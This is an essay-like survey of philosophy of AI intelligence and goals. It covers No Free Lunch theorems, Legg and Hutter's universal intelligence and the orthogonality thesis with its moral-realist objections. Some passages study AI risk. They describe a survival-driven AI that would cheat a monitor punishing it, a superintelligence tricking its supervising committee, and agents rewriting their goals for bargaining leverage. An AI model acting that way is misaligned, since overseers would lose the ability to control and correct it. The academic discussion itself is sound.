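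Kelly bases his prediction on the trade-offs that engineers always face. They can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist would. This may be true, but a superintelligence would only have to outperform people, not every specialised machine. A major-league center fielder can outrun most people without being the world's best sprinter.

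Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. *If Anyone Builds It*, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that progress can meet bottlenecks. But it argues that those bottlenecks need not occur near the human level. Animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet people are far ahead of chimpanzees.

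We can add a human advantage to the example with a fourth task, on which B scores 50 and C scores 20. C then no longer dominates B. If the first three tasks share the remaining weight equally, B scores higher overall only when the fourth task counts for more than a third of the total. Someone who cares especially about that task might give it that much weight. For most other purposes C would still be the better system, so a few exceptions need not make a ranking useless.

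### What the No Free Lunch theorems assume

Some critics of the idea of general intelligence appeal to the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. The theorems don't apply to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it weights problems unequally.

A row of four lamps, each either on or off, has 16 possible arrangements. Two learners see the first three lamps and have to predict the fourth. One always predicts that it will match the third, and the other always predicts the opposite. Each pattern of the first three lamps appears in two arrangements, one with the fourth lamp on and one with it off, so each learner is right in exactly 8 of the 16. Even three lit lamps give no reason to expect the fourth to be lit, because we are counting every arrangement equally.

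*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) considers a program that searches for the lowest point in a landscape by always heading downhill. Averaged over all possible landscapes, it does no better than a program that always heads uphill. Scientists often use cross-validation, choosing the method that predicts best on data they have held back. Averaged over all possible problems, they would do just as well choosing the method that predicts worst on those data.

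The no-free-lunch results depend on giving every possible problem the same weight. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) objects that a uniform average over functions puts the vast majority of its weight on ones that are almost random. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states a standard bound on how rare regularity is. No more than about 1 in 512 strings of 0s and 1s of a given length has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

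Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe a sharper version of the no-free-lunch theorem. When all the functions in a finite set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling a function's values among its inputs always produces another function in the set. A set of realistic landscapes doesn't have this property. If we cut a map of the Alps into tiny squares and shuffled them, we would get a jumble of cliffs that resembles no real mountain range. Igel and Toussaint argue that the kinds of problem that matter in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

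Wolpert uses the uniform average to prove results about what happens without it, but he doesn't recommend it. To find how well a method will do, we multiply its performance on each problem by the probability of that problem and add up the products. A method does well if it suits the problems that actually occur. Methods for planning delivery routes, for example, suit the kinds of route that researchers care about. Legg and Hutter's formula has much the same form, with their weights in place of the probabilities.

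*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the no-free-lunch theorems absurd for real situations, and adds that the theorems would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience. This is a fair answer to the claim that the theorems rule out general intelligence. But Wolpert points out that knowing the world isn't uniform doesn't tell us which method suits it. If we average over all the ways in which the probabilities could differ, every method ties again. He also says that people who try to refute the theorems by preferring hypotheses with short programs have assumed a particular set of probabilities. Legg and Hutter's preference for simple environments is an assumption of this sort, which may be a good one but can't be derived from mathematics alone.

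### Changing the reference machine

Even someone who accepts Occam's razor needs a way to decide which environments are simple. Legg and Hutter's formula treats an environment as simpler if a shorter program can describe it, but which programs are short depends on the choice of reference machine.

The choice of universal machine matters little for sequence prediction. Switching machines changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, which limits how many extra errors a predictor can make. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that no comparable limit holds for intelligence scores. Changing an environment's complexity by 10 bits changes its weight in the score by a factor of 1,024.

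Agents X and Y, from the earlier example of Legg and Hutter's formula, show how changing the reference machine can reverse a ranking. X earned 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.9 in the more complex one, while Y earned 0.7 and 0.1. The complexities were 1 and 3 bits, and Y won by 0.3625 to 0.3125. If another reference machine swapped the two complexities, the weights would swap too, and X would win by 0.5 to 0.1375.

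- X now scores (0.4 × 0.125) + (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.5.
- Y now scores (0.7 × 0.125) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.1375.

X wins easily, though neither agent has changed in any way.

Leike and Hutter prove that changing the reference machine can change scores by much larger amounts. With a suitable machine, any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores as close as we like to the maximum. AIXI gets the highest score when we measure it with its own reference machine, but its score can be arbitrarily close to zero when we use another.

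For example, in one environment the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward forever or no reward forever. If a machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first move. The measure still includes every other computable environment, but together they contribute less than 0.001 to the score.

The choice of machine also affects how AIXI behaves, because AIXI bases its initial beliefs on program lengths. Leike and Hutter describe a version that starts out almost certain that any departure from some fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy brings in a modest reward, this version never departs from it, so it never gets evidence against that belief. If the task is to predict bits and the policy gets one in three right, this version keeps doing worse than random guessing.

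Leike and Hutter regard these reference machines as unnatural, and finding a natural one might let us exclude them. They report that Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010. He let universal machines simulate one another, with probabilities that depended on the length of the translating programs, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over the machines, but none exists. We could instead require the machine to have a short translation into some accepted machine, but then we would have to choose that machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on this choice.

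*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a further problem, which remains even if everyone agrees on a reference machine. Legg and Hutter intended to favour simple environments, but their weighting is so steep that environments with a complexity above 100 bits, which are almost all of them, have almost no effect on an agent's score.

We also can't avoid weights by relying on dominance, as we could with system C. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no policy dominates any other. For any policy, however foolish, there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish everything else. C could dominate because we had limited the comparison to three tasks. The phrase "domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence limits the comparison in the same way.

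### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

These theorems are relevant to a public argument from December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* (2025) reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, made the remark on a podcast. He said human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. People are bad at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play. Computers have been able to do calculus well for decades, but robots still can't do what any cat can.

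Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are extremely general. He accepted that the No Free Lunch theorem means every finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and AI foundation models are both roughly universal computers, which could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed what was impressive about chess, which is that people invented it, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

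Hassabis's distinction is useful because a system can be very capable across the problems that arise on Earth without doing well across all computable environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, the model of universal intelligence. AIXI would start with no knowledge of Earth. An ordinary self-driving system has a good deal of such knowledge built in, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

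LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal. They deny having confused the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a universal computer, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that we feel general because we don't notice the problems we can't handle.

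The sliver is tiny, but most of what lies outside it is noise. We don't usually call someone narrow because they can't memorise an endless list of random digits. Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that true generality isn't feasible. The theorem supports LeCun's claim that no learner succeeds without assumptions about its problems, but Hassabis had already granted this. The theorem doesn't favour specialists, because over all possible problems they perform the same on average as every other learner.

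Goldfeder and colleagues need a separate argument about resources to favour specialists. They say that a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But a learner can wait until it meets a task before preparing for it, as people do when they take up a new trade. Limited resources do restrict how many tasks it can master in a given time, which is a better reason than the theorem to expect some specialisation.

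Leike and Hutter's results support LeCun more than Hassabis. If universal intelligence depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, it can't serve as a neutral measure of how general people are. This does little to weaken Hassabis's main claim, which concerns general rather than universal intelligence. But the results do weaken his appeal to universal computation, because they show that being able to run any program doesn't guarantee finding the right one. AIXI has unlimited time and memory, yet with bad initial beliefs it fails to learn because it never takes the actions that would give it the data it needs.

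Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun reserves it for the ability to solve nearly all possible problems, a standard that people clearly fail to meet. Hassabis applies it to the wide range of things that people have learned to do. His use is closer to the ordinary one, but it relies on a human list of what counts as wide.

### What would justify the weights

Another objection to pluralism is that "intelligent" means little if it applies to every surviving species. Oldenburg and colleagues, who raise this objection, suggest that it would then be more useful to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is. The objection is strong against pluralists who refuse all comparisons between different kinds of mind, because on their view we can't even say that a person is more intelligent than a clam.

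The objection largely doesn't apply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's version. They can say that people achieve a wider range of goals than clams do by almost any plausible way of counting. Their view doesn't rank some pairs, such as A and B, but we already accept this with many useful words. We can call a champion all-rounder fitter than a beginner without deciding whether a distance runner is fitter than a weightlifter.

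To rank every pair of systems, we would need weights that don't depend on the taste of whoever is measuring. They could come from the purpose of the ranking. An employer could weight each task by the hours that staff spend on it, and the index would then help to predict how much work a system could take over. These weights wouldn't be arbitrary, but the index would measure usefulness to that employer, and a hospital and a shipping firm would get different rankings.

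A scale could also weight problems by how often agents actually meet them. Wolpert shows that performance depends on which problems agents meet, and researchers could in principle sample these. But an ant, a person and a chatbot meet very different problems, so someone would still have to decide whose to sample. That decision might be less contentious than it sounds, because people can sometimes agree on a weighting in practice before anyone can state it. Wolpert notes that nearly all scientists trust tests on unseen data, although the assumption about the world behind that trust is very hard to write down.

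The choice would also matter less if a system that did better on one task nearly always did better on the others. Most pairs would then look like B and C, and any sensible set of weights would rank systems in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel acknowledge this when they write that a single number loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. Researchers can measure how strongly abilities are correlated among AI systems.

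## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals intelligent systems could have, while even a perfect ranking of those systems would measure only how well each one can pursue its goals. The thesis applies as long as some possible agents are far better than others at working out how to get what they want, so it doesn't require a total order of intelligence.

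Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its usual form in 2012, though *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) finds it implicit in earlier work by Yudkowsky. Armstrong defended it at length the following year in *General Purpose Intelligence*. His earlier draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, explains that he was arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". According to a comment on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, the belief that smarter AI would necessarily be good was surprisingly popular at the time.

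### Three versions of the thesis

Bostrom states the possibility version of the thesis, in which "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". "More or less" allows for exceptions, and "in principle" means that such agents are logically possible, not that they would be easy to build.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the possibility version of the thesis from a strong version, on which an agent need be no more complicated than its goal requires. If a paperclip maximiser could exist, but only with a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are and also made it a worse planner, the possibility version would be true but the strong version false. The strong version would also fail if agents had special trouble staying committed to some goals, or building successors that shared them.

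Armstrong thinks that Bostrom's thesis, taken literally, is false, because a few goals don't fit with high intelligence. He defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. For agents that people could build, he argues only that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final goals. In his draft, he claimed that if we can build human-level AI at all, we can build it with any goal, but in the published paper he reduces this to a very broad range of goals.

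The practical version is the prediction that the AI systems people build will show little link between capability and goals. The name of the thesis encourages people to read it this way, because statisticians often call uncorrelated variables orthogonal. But a combination of capability and goals can be possible without being common, just as a person can type almost any string of letters but very few emails are random strings.

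Some critics think that arguments about AI risk rely on this shift from a weaker claim to a stronger one. A reader commenting on the 2023 post *Orthogonality is expensive* calls the possibility version trivially true, since it only requires that an AI with a given goal be physically possible. It doesn't show that all goals are equally likely, or that an AGI will have goals at all. Someone in the same discussion observes that people who think disaster is likely usually mean the stronger claim that a typical AI built by humans won't have recognisably human values.

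The original papers give the critics some support. Armstrong's abstract summarizes Bostrom's thesis as saying that goals and intelligence levels are "independent of each other", and Bostrom writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals". *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes another formulation of his that calls them "independent variables" and puts the caveats only in parentheses. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the thesis for assuming "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which is more than the possibility version requires.

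Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong argues for the practical version, though. Bostrom expects simple goals to be easier to build in than humanlike ones, so he doesn't think all goals are equally likely. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence to produce good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets it in the same cautious way, as the claim that great skill at reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal.

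Yudkowsky and Soares make both the possibility claim and the practical claim, but treat them separately. In *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, they first state the possibility claim, then add that superintelligences built with current methods could in practice end up with an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers would struggle to predict or shape. In *Orthogonality*, from the same source, they accept that the thesis has no bearing on how easy it is to instil a given goal. The practical claim therefore needs separate evidence about what training does.

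### Why reasoning might not supply goals

One argument for the thesis is that there are a great many possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but Bostrom points out that their brains were nearly identical, so their minds were similar compared with the full range of possible minds. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky of how easily we forget how different other minds could be. Illustrators for old science-fiction magazines drew bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, wrongly assuming that a giant insect would find women attractive.

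Yudkowsky adds that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and each is another chance for a claim of the form "some mind has this property" to be true. He admits that this argument works equally well for any property. It helps correct the idea that an AI would be a strange new kind of person, but it can't show that a particular combination is possible, because some things, such as drawing a square circle, are impossible for any mind.

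A more specific argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Everitt and colleagues connect the thesis to his view that reason is the slave of passion and that we can never derive a passion by reasoning. According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief can't make someone act unless they also have a desire. For example, two people may both believe that there is soup in the kitchen, but only the one who is hungry will go and get it.

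Bostrom uses this theory to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would motivate it to act well. If Hume is right, the beliefs would motivate the agent only if it already wanted to do good.

Yudkowsky draws on a related idea of Hume's, the gap between "is" and "ought". If we see that the sun is shining and know that sunlight warms the air, we can work out that it is warm outside. To conclude that we ought to go out, we need a further premise, such as that being warm is better than being cold. Hume doubted that such premises could ever follow from facts alone. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that an agent can answer factual questions without answering questions about what is good. On his account, a paperclip maximiser that kills people only works out which actions lead to more paperclips.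 It doesn't disagree with us about the value of human life, because it never considers that question.

Philosophers still disagree about the Humean theory, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if the theory is false. If some beliefs can motivate an agent on their own, the agent might still have desires strong enough to override them, as a smoker's craving can override her belief that she should stop. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire beliefs of that kind. Finally, it might be possible to build a system in which nothing corresponds to human beliefs and desires, and to make it pursue any goal.

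Some of these replies are stronger than others. An agent with overriding desires would behave like a paperclip maximiser, but its moral beliefs would still weakly motivate it to do other things. The reply about alien systems works only if someone could build such a system for any given goal, which is most of what the thesis claims. The remaining reply is that an intelligent agent might lack the motivating beliefs, but whether it could depends on what we mean by "intelligent".

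Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at choosing means to ends. To show how little this definition includes, he uses a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about pain in the normal way except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be a brilliant planner, who might for instance book every painful operation for a Tuesday.

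Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to understand them. Some moral realists, who believe such facts exist, doubt that a superb reasoner could lack that faculty.

Defining intelligence so narrowly makes the thesis easier to defend but also limits what it covers. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in a broader sense elsewhere. Yudkowsky isn't much interested in definitions that reserve the word for agents with reasonable ends. An agent that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, would be just as powerful if we refused to call it intelligent.

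### Planning without loving paperclips

In Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the strong version, aliens credibly offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each course of action would produce and look for one that produced many. We would also keep eating, because we would need to stay alive to make paperclips. We could do all this planning without liking paperclips. Yudkowsky concludes that another agent could do the same planning and act on it without being paid, simply because it wanted paperclips.

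*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same argument about tiny titanium cubes. Someone who has to sell cubes to feed a family won't stop making them after noticing that cubes are boring. A mind with the cube-making calculations "hooked right into the action system" wouldn't stop either. It might do very well on a written ethics exam, because it could calculate what people consider right, but those calculations wouldn't control what it did.

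One objection is that an agent with no curiosity would be bad at science. Yudkowsky replies that if we can see that studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, an equally good planner can see it too. This assumes the agent is already that good at planning. People became good at science partly by investigating things that had no obvious use, and the reply doesn't show that a system could learn as much if it had only ever cared about paperclips. But Yudkowsky's claim is about which minds are possible, however they come to exist, so this is a bigger problem for the practical version of the thesis than for his.

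The same planning can serve different goals. For example, an AI system that manages a paperclip factory has to choose one of three plans for the month. Its model of the world predicts how many paperclips would be made and how many workers would be injured under each plan. A utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, then determines the choice. Function A gives one point per million paperclips. Function B does the same but subtracts two points for every injury.

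| Plan | Paperclips (millions) | Injuries | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at full speed | 8 | 6 | 8 | −4 |
| Run at normal speed | 7 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Repair the machines, then speed up | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

The system makes the same predictions with either function, but with function A it repairs the machines and then speeds up, while with function B it runs them at normal speed.

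Better predictions wouldn't make the two choices the same. The 8 million figure for full speed is an average, based on a 50% chance that the machines keep working and make 12 million paperclips and a 50% chance that they break down after 4 million. Suppose the system studies the machines more closely and learns that they have a 75% chance of keeping working. The average rises to (0.75 × 12) + (0.25 × 4) = 10 million. Full speed is now the best plan under A, with 10 points. Under B it scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the system still chooses normal speed. With function A, the improved forecast makes the system switch to full speed, which doubles the expected injuries from 3 to 6.

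The example proves that goals can be separated from planning skill in one kind of design. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes this design as a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks them, and a planner that finds the best plan. Engineers can replace any of the three without changing the others. Armstrong agrees that the thesis is trivially true for an AI built this way.

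The example doesn't prove that systems produced by machine learning have this design. Planning everything from scratch takes a lot of computation, so engineers often train a system to learn a policy, a rule that maps situations directly to actions. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that a policy learned for one reward function may be very bad for another. Replacing the reward function after training wouldn't by itself change the policy, which already reflects the old one. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* puts essentially all supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, in the same category as learned policies.

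The world model in the factory example predicts injuries, although function A never uses those predictions. A real system trained only to make paperclips might never have learned to predict injuries, and switching it to function B would then require new learning as well as a new goal.

### What it would cost to deny the thesis

Armstrong accepts that neural networks and people don't have a separate utility function that someone could replace, so he looks for arguments that don't depend on one. He starts with AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run. AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives, and we can turn any measurable goal into a reward. If we asked a similar super-agent to design an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve the super-agent's goal, it would design the most effective one possible. Armstrong concludes that this AI could exist, even though the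 super-agent couldn't.

This guarantees less than it seems to. If some goal really did cripple every physical agent that had it, the super-agent's best design would merely be the least crippled one. Armstrong's own wording is conditional, since he says the AI can exist if the super-agent can succeed. The thought experiment works better as a challenge to critics. Anyone who denies the thesis must believe that there is some goal, G, that no efficient agent in the real world could have. Armstrong lists several consequences of this belief, including these:

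- A human society with huge resources and a million years to spend could not design an efficient agent with goal G.
- A rich society that badly wanted to achieve G could not do so.
- No training and no evolutionary pressure could produce an efficient agent with goal G.

Armstrong thinks the claim about a society that wants G contradicts everything we know about human nature. He acknowledges that the consequences all follow from the original denial, so they aren't separate evidence against it. They show how much someone has to believe to reject the thesis for even one goal.

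Armstrong then turns to AI that people could build, starting at the human level. Human goals already vary enormously, as saints, serial killers and conceptual artists show, and anyone who could build a human-level AI could probably give it any goal that a person has had. To extend the range beyond human goals, he notes that someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and that the gun doesn't change how intelligent they are. He suggests building a similar threat into the AI system. One part of the program would measure progress towards G and punish the other part, a human-level AI whose overriding goal was to survive.

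It is debatable whether the combined system would really have G as a final goal. The only goal of the part doing the work is to survive, and it would presumably cheat the monitor if it could. By Armstrong's behavioural test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. The system could pass this test while it worked as intended, but that might not satisfy someone who cares about an agent's internal motivation. Armstrong adds that if the part doing the work were anything like a human, it would soon adopt G as its own goal.

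He considers the thesis most vulnerable for superintelligent AI, because the process that creates such a system might only be able to produce one with certain goals. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under convergence, all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under incompleteness, the only limit would be that none of them could have goals from certain large categories. He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because designers who saw it coming would try hard to prevent it, and designers with immoral goals would try to make an AI that didn't care about morality. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness.

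Another of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then chooses whichever is best for G. In the factory example, the oracle would supply the predictions and the human-level AI would supply the utility function. He concludes that anyone who thinks superintelligent AI couldn't have goal G must also think that oracles are impossible to build.

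This works only if the human-level AI thinks of the right questions and the oracle has no aims of its own that would distort its answers. Armstrong discusses a similar difficulty with a different proposal, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence and makes it work towards G. He concedes that this would fail if the superintelligence were so much more intelligent that it could trick or seduce any committee.

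Yudkowsky also points to the formulas researchers have written for agents with vast computing power, all of which leave the choice of utility function open. He argues that a critic who expects all AIs to end up valuing sapient life would have to explain why practical versions of these agents could exist if they protected life but not if they made paperclips.

The thesis could also fail without making AI any safer. Yudkowsky reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals would remain stable in powerful AI systems that reflect on themselves. Those goals might not include friendliness to humans. If so, the thesis would be false, but aligning AI would be harder than the thesis's defenders suppose.

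### The exceptions

A simple mind may lack the processing power for a complicated goal, as well as the memory. Bostrom notes that an agent needs processing power to connect a goal to its decisions. A thermostat, for example, can't have justice as a goal. Armstrong adds extreme cases that even a powerful mind couldn't handle, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that an agent needs twenty years to look up every time it checks the goal.

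Goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence are also exceptions. Bostrom's example is a mind that wants to be stupid, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. The same applies to an agent whose goal is to impress people who want it to be less effective. Yudkowsky also excludes goals that specify how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips.

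Other goals are impossible for anyone to achieve. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, even if aliens paid them to. Yudkowsky doesn't count this against the strong version, because the difficulty lies in the goal itself. Armstrong thinks an agent could still have an impossible goal. An agent that wanted to disprove a basic rule of logic would try to show that logic is inconsistent, as mathematicians have occasionally done.

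The thesis also does not apply to every design. AIXI-tl, a computable variant of AIXI, can only have goals about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so engineers would find it hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the world. Yudkowsky accepts this because he claims only that, for each goal, some possible design could pursue it. Developers who are limited to a few methods of building AI might therefore be able to build systems with far fewer goals.

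*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent's final goals can also depend on which other agents are around. An agent normally has reason to protect its goals from change, but bargaining can give it a reason to change them. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing. If one can see that the other would hate to get less than $80, it will probably give the other $80. An agent that wanted money to make paperclips might therefore add this hatred to its own utility function, expecting to make more paperclips as a result.

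More intelligent agents would probably understand such opportunities better, so their final goals would depend partly on their intelligence. Changing goals in this way only works if other agents can see at least part of the change, and it is only worth doing if the agent cares how they treat it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the thesis applies in full to an agent far more powerful than everyone around it. An agent with a few powerful rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. If many equally matched agents were competing to survive, those that kept their original goals would die out, and the survivors might end up with nearly identical utility functions.

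Miller and colleagues use these cases to distinguish a strong thesis, that more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that this is possible in some environment. Their examples count only against their strong thesis, which differs from Yudkowsky's strong version. They also doubt that the survivors would always converge, since agents might agree to limit the competition, or aggressive and passive types might keep coexisting. Any convergence would favour goals that help an agent survive by winning allies and making credible threats, and these goals need not include concern for people.

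## The objection that high intelligence brings moral knowledge

Many people who reject the orthogonality thesis expect a superintelligence to work out what is right and then do it. Their argument has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them (moral realism).
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).

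It follows that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. The mathematician Olle Häggström raised this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). The philosopher Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

Each premise has respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% did the same for internalism. The survey had no question about whether we can know moral truths, but few philosophers now deny that we can. Fewer specialists accept the whole argument than accept each premise. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share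 is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

### What supports each premise

Moral realists think that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths, if there are any, with mathematical ones, which a machine could discover as well as we can. People who deny realism can still oppose torture, but they can't say that a torturer who sincerely disagrees is wrong about something independent of human attitudes.

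We expect better reasoners to make fewer mistakes in other subjects, and the second premise extends this expectation to morality. Denying that anyone could know moral truths would undermine our own moral knowledge too, but a critic can instead deny only that intelligence is enough to know them. Even *Against Coercion*, which is sympathetic to the argument, says there is only "a decent chance" that people and AI would agree on moral values, because it is unclear how anyone discovers moral truths.

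Internalism fits everyday experience. If a friend becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong, we expect her to feel some pressure to stop. Externalists, who reject internalism, need another explanation of why moral judgements move people so reliably, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* treats as central. According to *Metaethics* (Finlay 2012), they answer that a moral judgement motivates people only if they have some relevant desire. Most people want to do what is right, but an AI might not.

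Realism and internalism are hard to combine. Bromwich (2013) points out that internalism doesn't require moral judgements to be beliefs, since they could be attitudes more like desires. That would easily explain why they motivate, but there would then be no moral truths for a superintelligence to discover. If moral judgements are beliefs about facts, anyone who uses the argument has to reject Hume's view that no belief moves people without a desire. According to Finlay, some philosophers reject it by saying that certain beliefs can motivate on their own, while others say that moral judgements are a third kind of mental state, with features of both beliefs and desires.

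Followers of Immanuel Kant try to derive morality from what it takes to act for reasons. In the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's version, anyone who pursues a goal has to regard it as good. She argues that goals are good only because rational beings choose them, so anyone who pursues a goal must also value rational beings, including other people. If she is right, a rational paperclip maximiser would contradict itself by killing people for their iron. Otherwise, an agent that consistently pursues immoral goals may be making no error of reasoning.

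Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, describes two problems for this approach: definite moral requirements can't be derived from agency alone, and a theory that starts with the individual can't account for the social side of morality. It is also doubtful that an AI must regard its goals as good. The factory system described earlier ranks plans by how many paperclips they produce, which doesn't require judging whether paperclips are good. A Kantian could say that such a system isn't really an agent, but it would be just as dangerous.

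### The amoralist

Amoralists are people who seem to make moral judgements but don't care about them. According to Bromwich, externalists cite psychopaths and people with depression as real examples. A depressed man might judge that he ought to visit his father but feel no inclination to go.

Many internalists reply that an amoralist isn't sincerely making moral judgements. When he says that lying is wrong, he may only mean that other people call it wrong, or he may not fully grasp the concept. Dung builds his main argument on this reply. He says internalism is a claim about when we are entitled to say that someone is making a moral judgement, and that one condition is that the person is motivated by it. It is not a prediction that learning about morality will cause an agent to behave well. So an internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics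 and not be motivated by them at all.

Internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the system wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which, as Dung says, "is not comforting".

The argument from realism therefore depends on two meanings of "know". If knowing moral truths means being able to answer moral questions correctly, a superintelligence would probably know them, but internalism doesn't imply that this knowledge would motivate it. If knowing them requires sincere moral judgement, the knowledge would motivate a superintelligence, but high intelligence might not produce that knowledge.

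A realist could answer that understanding why killing is wrong is an intellectual achievement, and that a system without this understanding would be less intelligent than it could be. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly without it. He thereby protects his thesis but concedes that a system with this understanding might be drawn towards good goals.

Even then, the motivation might be too weak to determine what the system does. Suppose the factory system gets one point per million paperclips, and its moral beliefs make it subtract w points per injury. The repair plan produces 9 million paperclips and three injuries, so it scores 9 − 3w. Normal speed produces 7 million paperclips and one injury, so it scores 7 − w. The system therefore chooses normal speed only if w is greater than 1. If w is 0.5, its moral beliefs motivate it, but it still chooses the repair plan.

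Many internalists accept that other motives can override moral motivation, or claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and an AI might be neither. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* predicts that a staunch realist will insist that true moral beliefs would overwhelm every other motive. That claim is much stronger than internalism, and people who knowingly do wrong seem to be evidence against it.

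### Agents with no reason to change their goals

Dung also considers an argument that doesn't rely on internalism. He attributes one version to Müller and Cannon, who argue that if people can reconsider their goals, a superintelligence should be able to as well. The philosopher Peter Railton, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths among other evidence, suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might seriously damage its ability to solve other problems.

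Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not about whether moral reasoning depends on intelligence. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips might be the best moral philosopher in the world and be able to reconsider its goals, but it would usually have reason to keep that goal, as Bostrom argued.

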